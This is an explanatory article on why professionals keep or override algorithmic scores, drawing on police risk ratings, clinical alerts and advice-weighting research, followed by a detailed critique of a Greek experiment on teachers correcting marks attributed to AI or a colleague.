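# Why experts accept or override an algorithm's score: perceived ability and responsibility

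## What does it mean to defer to a score or override it?

Schools, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use computer systems to propose a grade, a diagnosis or a risk rating, but leave the final decision to a professional. The proposed number or category is an algorithmic score, and the professional who decides whether to change it before it takes effect is the reviewer. Reviewers can keep the score or override it, which means replacing it with a different one. Institutions rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, and psychologists and engineers have studied how well they do this since at least the early 1990s. Much of that research is about deference, which means keeping a score, or moving one's own judgement towards it, because of where it came from.

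Spanish police officers review such scores when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. The officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent in a system called VioGén, which adds up the weighted answers and proposes one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer, who also has the woman's account, then sets the final level, which determines how much police protection she receives. In the version that the auditing organisation Eticas described in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers could raise the proposed level but not lower it. Eticas cites a 2014 figure that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases, and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation.

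That may well be true, but the 95% agreement rate isn't enough to show it. An officer who studied every file and agreed with the system 19 times out of 20 would not be deferring to it, but would leave the same record as one who deferred by clicking through without reading.

### Four outcomes

To judge a review, one has to know whether the score was right as well as whether the reviewer kept it.

| | Reviewer keeps the score | Reviewer changes the score |
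|---|---|---|
| Score is right | The decision is right | The reviewer adds an error |
| Score is wrong | The error goes through | The reviewer may correct the error |

The last cell includes "may" because overriding a wrong score doesn't always correct it when there are more than two options. If the system proposes "low" for a case that deserves "high", an officer who raises it to "medium" still gives it the wrong score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice, uses the usual terms for the two failures, over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice.

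Suppose a system scores 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer corrects all 50, leaving no errors. A second reviewer misses all 50 and changes 50 correct scores instead, leaving 100 errors. Both have an override rate of 5%. A third reviewer who changes nothing leaves 50 errors, fewer than the second. Despite this, eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often they switched after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure takes account of whether the advice was correct.

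Studies of hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions show that doctors can override warnings often and still be right in most cases. A warning differs from a score, but the doctor still chooses whether to heed it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In the study with the highest rate, reviewers checked the overrides against guidelines and published evidence and judged 84.5% of them appropriate. In another study, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems, and only 29.4% of those overrides were judged appropriate. The doctors who overrode more often were apparently also right more often when they did so. These figures cover only the alerts that doctors rejected, so they don't show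 how many of the alerts they followed should have been rejected.

A clinician can also override an alert and still partly act on it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. The most common reason they entered, in 42.8% of cases, was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions, so some of the overridden alerts may have changed the patient's care.

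Filling in the table also requires a standard of correctness independent of the reviewer and the system, which can be hard to find in real work. VioGén predicts new violence. If officers protect a woman because her risk level is high and nothing happens, the level may have been too high, or the protection may have worked. It would be unethical to withhold protection from a comparison group to find out. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a known answer, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

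### Weight of advice

When the score is a number, reviewers can also move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer first rates a case at 40, then sees an advised score of 60 and settles on 50. The reviewer has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

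People tend to give advice less weight than they should. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, so 0.5 is a reasonable benchmark for the weight of a peer's advice, but typical weights are around 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

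The same average weight can result from different ways of using advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from one who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Earlier researchers had found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies. In Love and colleagues' task, judging the proportions of two colours on a screen, most of the 89 participants averaged their own judgment with the advice. The difference matters for review because a person who switches between ignoring and adopting advice sometimes lets the source decide outright.

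A high weight also doesn't mean the decision was good. If the right answer in the example was 40, the reviewer was correct at the start and the advice made the estimate worse.

The measure also needs a first estimate, which many reviewers never give. The VioGén procedure, for example, goes straight from the form to a proposed level. Suppose a reviewer sees a score of 60 and enters 58. If the reviewer would have said 40 unaided, the weight is 18/20, or 0.9. If the reviewer would have said 58 anyway, the weight is 0. Without the first estimate, a researcher can't tell which case occurred. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review asked for a judgement before showing the advice. This solves the measurement problem but makes the procedure unlike much real work, since a person who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently.

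Seeing the score first also raises the problem of anchoring, in which a number that people see before they judge pulls their own estimate towards it. This can happen even when they have no particular faith in the number's source. For example, a reviewer who starts at 60 and adjusts downwards may stop too early.

Researchers can still compare reviewers who see a score with others who do not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment of this kind with prescribing software, in which correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%, compared with no support. Such a comparison measures the total effect of showing the output but does not separate anchoring from deference. The effect may also change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) therefore separate the effect of a first encounter from the effect of habituation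 in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials had dealt with such changes.

### Names for behaviour

Three terms recur in this research, and all of them are easy to mistake for explanations.

Automation bias is following a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Following the automated checklist counts as automation bias because the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Without such evidence, following it would still have been an error, but not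 automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two rival explanations for why people comply as the pilots did. One is that they follow the machine to save mental effort, and the other is that they trust it more than it deserves. The paper also distinguishes people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know of it and follow the machine anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, add a third possibility from experiments with a simulated life-support system, which is that some operators appear to look at the contradicting information without taking it in. The recorded error is the same whether an operator did not look or looked and sided with the machine. Telling operators that the system is fallible might help those who do not look, but it is less obvious that it would help those who look without taking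 the information in.

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than an equally good or worse human source. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm more weight than a human source that offers the same advice. Both terms require a comparison with a human source, because a reviewer who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.3 may be averse to algorithms or may discount everybody's advice.

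The word "aversion" has caused much confusion. It became popular through a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which later authors often cite as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that the paper showed only that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the 2015 paper's control conditions, participants chose the algorithm more often than the human forecast.

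Algorithm appreciation also differs from automation bias, which by definition involves wrong output. Appreciation means giving an algorithm extra weight, and this improves a decision when the algorithm is right.

A low override rate does not show which of these behaviours occurred, or why. Clerks in Polish job centres could reject the category that an algorithm assigned to an unemployed person. AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors. Either reason could lead a clerk to accept a category without believing that the algorithm was accurate.

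### Three senses of responsibility

The clerks' fear of their supervisors concerns responsibility, a word that researchers and officials use for at least three things.

Perceived responsibility here means how far the reviewer believes the source answers for its score. An officer, for example, might believe that the Spanish interior ministry vouches for each VioGén level and would have to account for a bad one. "Responsibility" can also mean how responsible the reviewer feels for what happens to the woman who made the complaint, or whom others, such as superiors, judges or journalists, will blame if she comes to harm. Accountability is the reviewer's own expectation of having to justify the decision or take the blame.

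Feeling responsible for a decision, expecting blame for it, and believing that someone answers for the algorithm's output need not go together. An officer can feel wholly responsible for a woman's safety and still expect no blame for keeping a "low" risk rating, because the system proposed it. A clerk can think that nobody answers for an algorithm's output but keep it because a supervisor might punish an override. Laws that require human oversight assign a duty to the reviewer, but they do not determine what the reviewer feels or expects.

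Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for a woman's level of protection, and inferred from the 95% figure that officers were delegating their agency to the system. This inference doesn't distinguish between different senses of responsibility. Officers might keep a level because they think the ministry answers for it, because they feel less responsible once a level is on the screen, because they expect trouble if they change it, or simply because they think it is correct.

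### Changing only the label

A label experiment tests whether beliefs about a score's source affect whether people keep the score. It holds the score constant and changes only the source label, meaning what people learn about who or what produced the score. Comparing an officer's response to VioGén with the same officer's response to a colleague would not rule out other reasons for keeping a score, because the two sources would also differ in accuracy and in the cases they got wrong.

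Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them revise their guesses. Some were told that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others were told that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply averaged the estimates. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The person weighed 164 pounds, so the greater reliance on the advice was justified.

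Participants were randomly assigned a label, and everyone saw the same number, 163. The gap of 0.15 therefore cannot come from better advice or from any pull of the number itself, which leaves what participants inferred from the label. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used the same logic in three experiments with 1,500 people who estimated the size of crowds in photographs. Participants gave more weight overall to advice "from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images" than to the same advice from "5,000 other people". But when the advice was twice the true number, its weight fell by about 11 percentage points under the crowd label and by more than 14 under the algorithm label.

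The design applies directly to professional work, such as a mark that a teacher may correct. If the experimenter also includes scores known to be wrong, the design can show whether a label leads people to accept more errors. Most of the existing evidence comes from lay people, who had no professional standing to lose. They were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review.

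A label changes several beliefs at once. "An algorithm" may suggest more skill at the task than "other participants", and also a source that nobody can hold to account. A difference between the two groups shows that some belief of this kind matters, but not which one. The size of the difference also depends on the human source. In Bailey and colleagues' data, describing the adviser as good instead of poor raised the weight of advice by 16 percentage points, about as much as the algorithm label did in the photograph experiment. If Logg and colleagues had attributed the 163-pound estimate to a doctor, the gap might have shrunk or reversed.

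## Do teachers correct a wrong mark less often when an AI gave it?

In an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, teachers who saw a mark that was too low corrected it less fully when they thought an AI had given it. When the mark was too high, the results were too imprecise to show whether its stated source mattered. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) overstates its novelty in presenting this as the first experimental evidence on whether experts can oversee an algorithm and correct it, since researchers had given pilots wrong automated advice more than 30 years earlier. But few experiments that vary the stated source of a judgment have used professionals, and this one gave them a task from their own job and also varied whether the mark was too high or too low.

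### The experiment

Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the subject they taught, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The survey randomly attributed this mark to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

The computer also determined whether the proposed mark was too low or too high. Each right answer was worth two points. In the harsh version, the student had four right answers and deserved 8, three points more than the proposed mark. In the lenient version, the student had one right answer and deserved 2, three points less than the proposed mark. Teachers could work out the correct mark from the list, and then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

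The main outcome was the grading fairness gap, the absolute distance between the teacher's final mark and the mark the work deserves:

grading fairness gap = |final mark − deserved mark|

In the harsh version, a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who raised it to 10 had a gap of 2.

Language models do make errors similar to proposing a 5 for both strong and weak work. Zhang (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a Cambridge-led study in which three models marked 761 undergraduate essays from British universities. The models' marks were closer to the middle than the examiners' marks. On average, the models gave a few points less to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and a few points more to essays marked at 50. In some subjects, marking too low may be the more common error. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compares language models with teaching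 assistants and finds that five of six models marked too harshly. An error of three points in ten is still large compared with those in the Cambridge-led study, and most teachers would presumably find a smaller one harder to spot.

### Harsh marks

| Proposed mark | Mean gap, colleague label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 | 0.003 |
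| Lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 | 0.685 |

The adjusted difference comes from a regression that accounts for each teacher's county, subject, age, education and several other characteristics. The 95% interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

If every teacher had kept the 5, the mean gap from the correct mark would have been 3 points. In the harsh version, the gap was 54% smaller than that when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark and 47% smaller when they thought an AI had, so they corrected only about half of the error in either case. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* and other accounts of the study focus on the difference between the labels, but most of the remaining error was present under both. The technology site Silicon Canals points out in a close reading of the paper that teachers who believed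 they were checking a colleague also ended up about 1.4 points from an answer they could read off the screen.

This shared error has at least two possible explanations. The 5 may have acted as an anchor, as Goulas and colleagues suggest. Or some teachers may have thought that work with four right answers out of five deserved less than 8, for example because the wrong answer concerned the most important part of the exercise. The experiment had no group that marked the same work without a proposed mark, which would have helped separate the two explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, did include a group that saw no AI suggestion. When the AI was wrong, tutors and lay participants who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who saw none.

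Without that group, the experiment also can't show which label affected the marks, only that the two labels led to different results. The AI label may have made teachers more willing to keep a harsh mark, or the colleague label may have made them more willing to change one. For example, a teacher might think that a colleague who gave good work a 5 was tired or careless, and so overrule the mark.

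The figure that most reports of the study quote is 22%. Goulas and colleagues get it by dividing the adjusted difference, 0.300, by the mean gap under the colleague label, 1.384. The raw means differ by 0.200, which is about 14%. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but by chance one group can still end up with more teachers from a county or subject where marking is strict. Adjusting for such differences is a normal thing to do and usually makes an estimate more precise. With only county and subject in the regression, the estimate is 0.264, or 19%. The uncertainty around any of these figures is larger than the differences between them, since the interval for the adjusted estimate runs from about 8% to 36% of the colleague gap. (The paper's text and its main table also give slightly different means, as Silicon Canals noticed, but the discrepancies are too small to affect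 the 22%.)

The label changed marks by two or three tenths of a point on a ten-point scale. That would rarely affect one student's prospects, but it could matter if a school used the same system for thousands of exercises and the errors all went in one direction.

These results don't show that teachers corrected the AI's mark less often, because the gap measures how far the final marks were from the right one. The mean gap would rise by 0.3 if ten more teachers in every hundred kept the 5 instead of raising it to 8, since each would add 3 points to the total. It would rise by the same amount if just as many teachers made a correction but each raised the mark by 0.3 points less. In the first case the label would have stopped a tenth of the teachers from correcting the mark, while in the second it would have had a small effect on all of them. Monash Business School states that the AI label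 substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, which fits the first case better, but the mean gaps don't distinguish between them. Goulas and colleagues have deposited the anonymised data, so other researchers can count how many teachers kept the 5.

Goulas and colleagues found the same result when they analysed the data in several other ways. In one analysis, they kept the sign of the gap, so that marks above and below the deserved mark could cancel out. In another, they dropped teachers who went past the deserved mark. They also moved the deserved mark up or down by a point to allow for disagreement about what the work was worth, which partly addresses the concern that some teachers thought the work deserved a 7.

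### Lenient marks

In the lenient version, the mean gap was slightly smaller under the AI label, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.685). The data don't establish the claim in Goulas and colleagues' summary that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels. The interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so the AI label could have reduced the gap by more than half a point or increased it by four tenths. It also includes 0.300, the estimate for harsh marks. The interval is too wide to show that the label made little difference, because it includes differences large enough to matter.

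This interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the one for harsh marks, although almost the same number of teachers saw each version (662 and 677). The likely reason is that teachers disagreed more about the weak exercise. Many probably dislike giving a 2, and those teachers can choose any higher mark.

The same reluctance may explain why the gaps were larger for lenient marks than for harsh ones under both labels. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who moved away from a strict mark tended to soften it. Silicon Canals points out that a general preference for higher marks brings teachers closer to 8 in the harsh version and takes them further from 2 in the lenient one. So the larger gap doesn't show that teachers are worse at noticing lenient errors. The mean gap for lenient marks under the AI label was still 1.813, about 40% less than if everybody had kept the 5. This contradicts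 the statement in the paper's introduction that teachers "fully close the gap" when an algorithm is lenient.

Goulas and colleagues tested whether the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks by putting all the teachers into one model with an interaction term, which estimates how much larger the effect is for harsh marks. They report that the term was positive and statistically significant, but give its size only in the supplement. The test was needed because the effect was significant for harsh marks and not for lenient ones, and the two estimates could have differed by chance.

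This is better evidence for the asymmetry than the separate results, but it may not be very robust. The two adjusted estimates differ by 0.408. If they were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The pooled model can give a firmer result because it estimates the effects of county, subject and teacher characteristics across all teachers together, and because teachers from the same counties contribute to both estimates. Still, the conclusion depends on how the model is set up, so it needs replication. Even a solid interaction would show only that the label matters more for harsh marks, not that it has no effect on lenient ones.

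The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* covers mistakes in general, but the experiment supports the claim only for harsh mistakes.

### The public plan

Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the experiment in December 2024, a few days before its planned start. Preregistration lets readers check whether researchers chose the design and main analysis before they saw the data.

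The public part of the plan describes 600 participants in two groups of 300, with a human giving the first mark in one group and an AI in the other. Its outcome is how close teachers' marks are to that first mark. The published study instead has 1,339 participants, four groups, and an outcome based on distance from the deserved mark. The public plan mentions "different hypothetical scenarios" but not harsh and lenient errors, though these may be in registry fields that are not public.

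The change in sample size looks harmless. Splitting each group in two requires about twice as many teachers, and the published study had roughly 335 per group, close to the planned 300.

The change of outcome also makes no difference to the label effect for marks between 5 and 8 in the harsh version. The distances from the first grader's 5 and the deserved 8 always add up to 3, so a teacher who gives 6 instead of 5 moves 1 point away from the first grader's mark and 1 point closer to the deserved one. Both outcomes would therefore show the same label effect. They can differ only for marks outside that range, and the harsh result held when the researchers left out marks above 8.

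The split by direction matters more, because the main finding depends on it. A simple average of the two adjusted estimates is about 0.10, and the published intervals suggest that it is not distinguishable from zero. The public plan describes only a plain comparison of the AI label with the colleague label, which might therefore have found no difference. This is a problem only if the researchers added the split later, rather than specifying it in the private fields. In that case, the p-value of 0.003 would overstate the strength of the evidence, and the result for harsh marks would be a promising lead that needs retesting.

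### Which teachers deferred more

In the harsh version, the label effect was statistically significant in four groups: teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.486). The effect was small and not distinguishable from zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their own skills lower. In the lenient version, the effect was not significant in any group.

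Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people one might expect to be the most capable and critical users of AI were the most likely to defer to it. But in the paper, Goulas and colleagues warn readers to interpret the group differences cautiously because the intervals for some groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. As with harsh and lenient marks, an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups don't reliably differ. The researchers also compared teachers by gender, experience, study abroad, school location and generosity in marking, and none of these made a significant difference. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look striking by chance.

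"Technologically confident" is a relative label here. Teachers rated their own skills from −5 to +5, and the median was 4, so a teacher below the median could still feel quite comfortable with technology. The results also don't show that confidence causes deference, since confident teachers may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

The humanities result could reflect the subject as well as the teacher. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an algorithm when the criteria for a good answer are less clear. But in this experiment every teacher had a list of right and wrong answers, so the criteria were unusually clear in all subjects. If the explanation is right, humanities teachers must have carried over habits from their ordinary marking.

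### What teachers say about AI marking

In a survey afterwards, the same teachers were lukewarm about AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average agreement that AI can mark fairly was 0.03. They averaged −1.03 on willingness to let it mark and −1.33 on whether this would be ethical. They were more open to AI for other purposes, and 48% used it at least weekly to prepare lessons, although 26% had never tried it and only 16% actively encouraged colleagues to use it.

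Some teachers explained their doubts in a comment box at the end. About three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations were about moral or ethical matters, mostly that an AI would not know about a student's circumstances. Teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Only a quarter were about technical limits, so a more accurate system would not resolve most of these objections.

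Teachers elsewhere similarly distinguish between help with marking and the mark itself. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a pilot with 19 American schoolteachers, participants valued fast feedback from an AI but distrusted its scores. An engineering teacher compared the tool to a new teaching assistant whose work the teacher still reviews before deciding the grade. When one teacher asked a class whether an AI could mark all their work, every student said no because they wanted the teacher to read it.

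Use of AI for marking varies widely between countries. In 2024, about a third of teachers in the OECD's international survey used AI for work, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark. In Uzbekistan, 85% of teachers who used AI used it for this purpose. According to Bett Brasil, a YouGov survey of 1,033 British teachers in June 2026 found that weekly use of AI had doubled in a year to 52%, but only 8% of users marked with it.

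Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising result was the gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved. But the averages don't show that individual teachers distrust AI and follow it anyway, because opinions varied a great deal. The standard deviation for willingness to let AI mark was 3.18 points, so many teachers must have been in favour. Those teachers may have kept the harsh AI marks while the sceptics corrected them. The larger effect among technologically confident teachers would fit that explanation, though it doesn't prove it. A direct test would compare the label effect for teachers with high and low opinions of AI, using opinions collected before the task. In this study, the researchers asked the general questions about AI at the end, after half the teachers had seen an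 algorithm make an obvious mistake.

After entering their mark, the teachers also rated the supposed grader's ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues use those ratings to explain why the label mattered.

### How far the result applies

The median teacher took 7.2 minutes to complete the survey, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each teacher who took part. No student received the mark, and the survey was anonymous, so no teacher had to defend a mark. In a school, a student who gets a 5 for work worth 8 may complain, which gives the teacher a reason to check. A teacher who overrules an official system may also have to explain why. The experiment left out both pressures, and it is hard to say which would be stronger.

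Goulas and colleagues also made the task much easier than ordinary marking, so that a failure to correct the mark would reflect reluctance to overrule its source rather than difficulty seeing the error. They acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers either rely on an algorithm more or think for themselves more. The result therefore can't be treated as a lower limit on deference in real classrooms, even though one might expect teachers to miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones.

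Every proposed mark in the experiment was wrong, so the results don't show how often teachers would change a correct one, or whether those who lean towards an AI's mark would do better with a system that is usually right. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), a registered follow-up by the same researchers, includes accurate suggestions and a group with no AI.

The survey covered only teachers in Greece who chose to answer an invitation. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 for all Greek schoolteachers, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of the profession. The survey described the human marker as a colleague, and the label might have mattered less if it had named a head teacher or an examination board instead.

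Two of the same researchers have since registered a trial with more realistic material. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), 3,000 teachers are due to mark real handwritten scripts. A third will work without AI, a third will use an ordinary chatbot, and the rest will use an assistant set up to give either fair or harsh advice.

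## Do beliefs about ability and responsibility explain the effect of the label?

The Greek teachers rated the supposed colleague or AI from −5 to +5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and understanding of the reasons for the mark. In their abstract, Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect on harsh marks to "higher perceived ability and responsibility of the algorithm". But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, which makes this explanation hard to accept as it stands. The statistical method they used to reach it can give the same result for two opposite patterns of belief.

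### How mediation analysis works

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Goulas and colleagues use a version from a 1986 paper by the psychologists Baron and Kenny, which Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, write as three regressions. Here the treatment is the AI label, the mediator is rated ability and the outcome is the grading fairness gap. Leaving out the error terms, the regressions are:

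gap = constant + c × label

rated ability = constant + a × label

gap = constant + c′ × label + b × rated ability

The label is 1 for the AI and 0 for the colleague, so c is the total effect of the AI label on the gap. Path a is the label's effect on rated ability. Path b is the difference in the gap between two teachers who saw the same label but whose ratings differ by one point. The direct effect, c′, is what remains of the label's effect when rated ability is held constant. The quantities are related as follows:

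indirect effect = a × b

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

Suppose the AI label raises rated ability by 1 point, and the gap is 0.2 larger for each extra point of rated ability. The indirect effect is then 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the total effect is 0.3, the direct effect is 0.1, and a researcher might report that perceived ability accounts for two thirds of the total.

Now suppose the label lowers rated ability by 1 point, and the gap is 0.2 smaller for each extra point of rated ability. The indirect effect is (−1) × (−0.2), which is also 0.2. In the first case, teachers rate the AI's ability higher and leave more of its error in place. In the second, they rate its ability lower, and it is the teachers who give the grader low ratings who leave more of the error. We can't tell these cases apart from the indirect effect alone.

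### The estimates for the five beliefs

| Belief | Harsh: indirect effect (95% interval) | Harsh: direct effect | Lenient: indirect effect (95% interval) | Lenient: direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.218 (0.106 to 0.329) | 0.124 | −0.285 (−0.394 to −0.175) | 0.112 |
| Responsibility | 0.143 (0.026 to 0.260) | 0.196 | −0.302 (−0.498 to −0.106) | 0.120 |
| Intent | 0.057 (−0.020 to 0.135) | 0.284 | −0.288 (−0.453 to −0.122) | 0.114 |
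| Fairness | 0.027 (−0.014 to 0.069) | 0.314 | −0.161 (−0.315 to −0.007) | −0.021 |
| Comprehension | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.008) | 0.348 | −0.138 (−0.272 to −0.004) | −0.035 |

For harsh marks, only the indirect effects through ability and responsibility have intervals that exclude zero. For lenient marks, all five indirect effects are negative and statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that teachers thought less of the AI and so corrected its lenient marks more thoroughly.

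The lenient version has five significant indirect effects even though the label had no detectable effect overall. This is possible because, as Imai and colleagues point out, a direct effect in the opposite direction can cancel an indirect one. But the beliefs can't be said to explain a difference in how teachers treated lenient marks, since the experiment didn't find one.

Goulas and colleagues calculate that ability accounts for 73% of the effect on harsh marks and responsibility for 47%. They get these shares by dividing the indirect effects by 0.300, the total effect from their main analysis. But the direct and indirect effects in the mediation results add up to about 0.34 for each belief. Dividing by that total gives 64% for ability and 42% for responsibility. The two totals probably differ because some teachers skipped the rating questions and were therefore left out of the mediation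 analysis.

With either divisor, the two shares add up to more than 100%. Silicon Canals attributes this to overlapping paths that the paper reports one at a time. The paper reports a separate direct effect for each belief, which suggests that each belief was tested in its own model, although the text describes the direct effects as what remains "after all mediators are included". If a model includes only ability, its estimate for ability also includes the influence of any other belief that is correlated with ability. All five indirect effects for lenient marks add up to −1.17, nearly seven times the total effect in the same models.

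Teachers apparently made little distinction between a fair grader and a responsible one. Goulas and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 for the fairness and responsibility ratings. Alpha measures how closely the answers to several questions go together, and for two questions whose answers vary about equally, 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8. Yet for harsh marks, responsibility counts as part of the explanation and fairness doesn't, even though the intervals for their indirect effects overlap.

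The evidence for responsibility is also weaker than the evidence for ability. Its p-value for harsh marks is 0.016, and a simple correction for testing five beliefs would raise it to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for ability would stay below the threshold after the same correction. Goulas and Megalokonomou's publicly registered plan lists identifying "the mechanisms" as an aim but doesn't mention any specific belief, so it offers no evidence that they expected these two to matter most.

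It is also unclear what teachers understood by responsibility. Goulas and colleagues sometimes describe the rating as a grader's "sense of responsibility" and sometimes as whether the grader is accountable for its decisions. A teacher could consider a colleague conscientious without expecting the colleague to answer for a bad mark. Only the belief that the grader is accountable bears on whether a reviewer can share the blame.

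### The sign problem

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient version, so path a is negative in both.

For lenient marks, the other results are consistent. The indirect effect is negative, so path b must be positive, and the paper confirms that teachers who rated the grader more highly had larger gaps. But for harsh marks the indirect effect is positive. If a is negative, b must be negative too, which means that teachers who thought the grader was more able ended up closer to the correct mark. This contradicts the paper's explanation that teachers leave a harsh mark in place because they think the AI is competent.

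When they discuss the harsh result, Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence than the human label. That would make their explanation work, but it contradicts their own description of the ratings. The same contradiction appears in Dolan's article about the study. Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers rated the AI as less competent and less accountable, and that their distrust did not make them more vigilant: "if anything, it went the other way". Dolan then attributes teachers' acceptance of harsh marks to their belief that the AI had high ability.

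The article gives only the products of a and b, so readers can't check the sign of either path from its mediation results. Anyone with the deposited data could settle the matter by comparing the average ability ratings under the two labels for harsh marks. The averages in the article do allow a rough reconstruction. Across both labels, rated ability averaged 0.670 for harsh marks and 1.033 for lenient ones. Goulas and colleagues state that the AI's ratings didn't change between the two versions, and that the lenient difference between colleague and AI was around 2 points. If half the teachers saw each label, the ratings must have been roughly these:

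| | Colleague's ability | AI's ability | Path a | Indirect effect | Implied path b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.218 | −0.17 |
| Lenient | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.285 | 0.14 |

The actual values will differ somewhat, because "around 2 points" is approximate and the paper's models adjust for teachers' characteristics. But the adjustment is unlikely to make −1.3 positive, because the labels were random and the groups were already similar.

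### Does a harsh grader seem more competent?

Goulas and colleagues noticed that the AI's disadvantage in rated ability was smaller for harsh marks than for lenient ones. They suggest that harshness signals competence, and cite *Brilliant but Cruel*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile.

Amabile tested whether people think negative critics are more intelligent than positive ones. The Dish (2014) reports that 55 students read excerpts from two book reviews that the same person had written for the *New York Times*. Amabile removed the reviewer's name and edited each excerpt to make a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers also seemed less likeable, but more competent even when independent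 judges thought the positive review was better.

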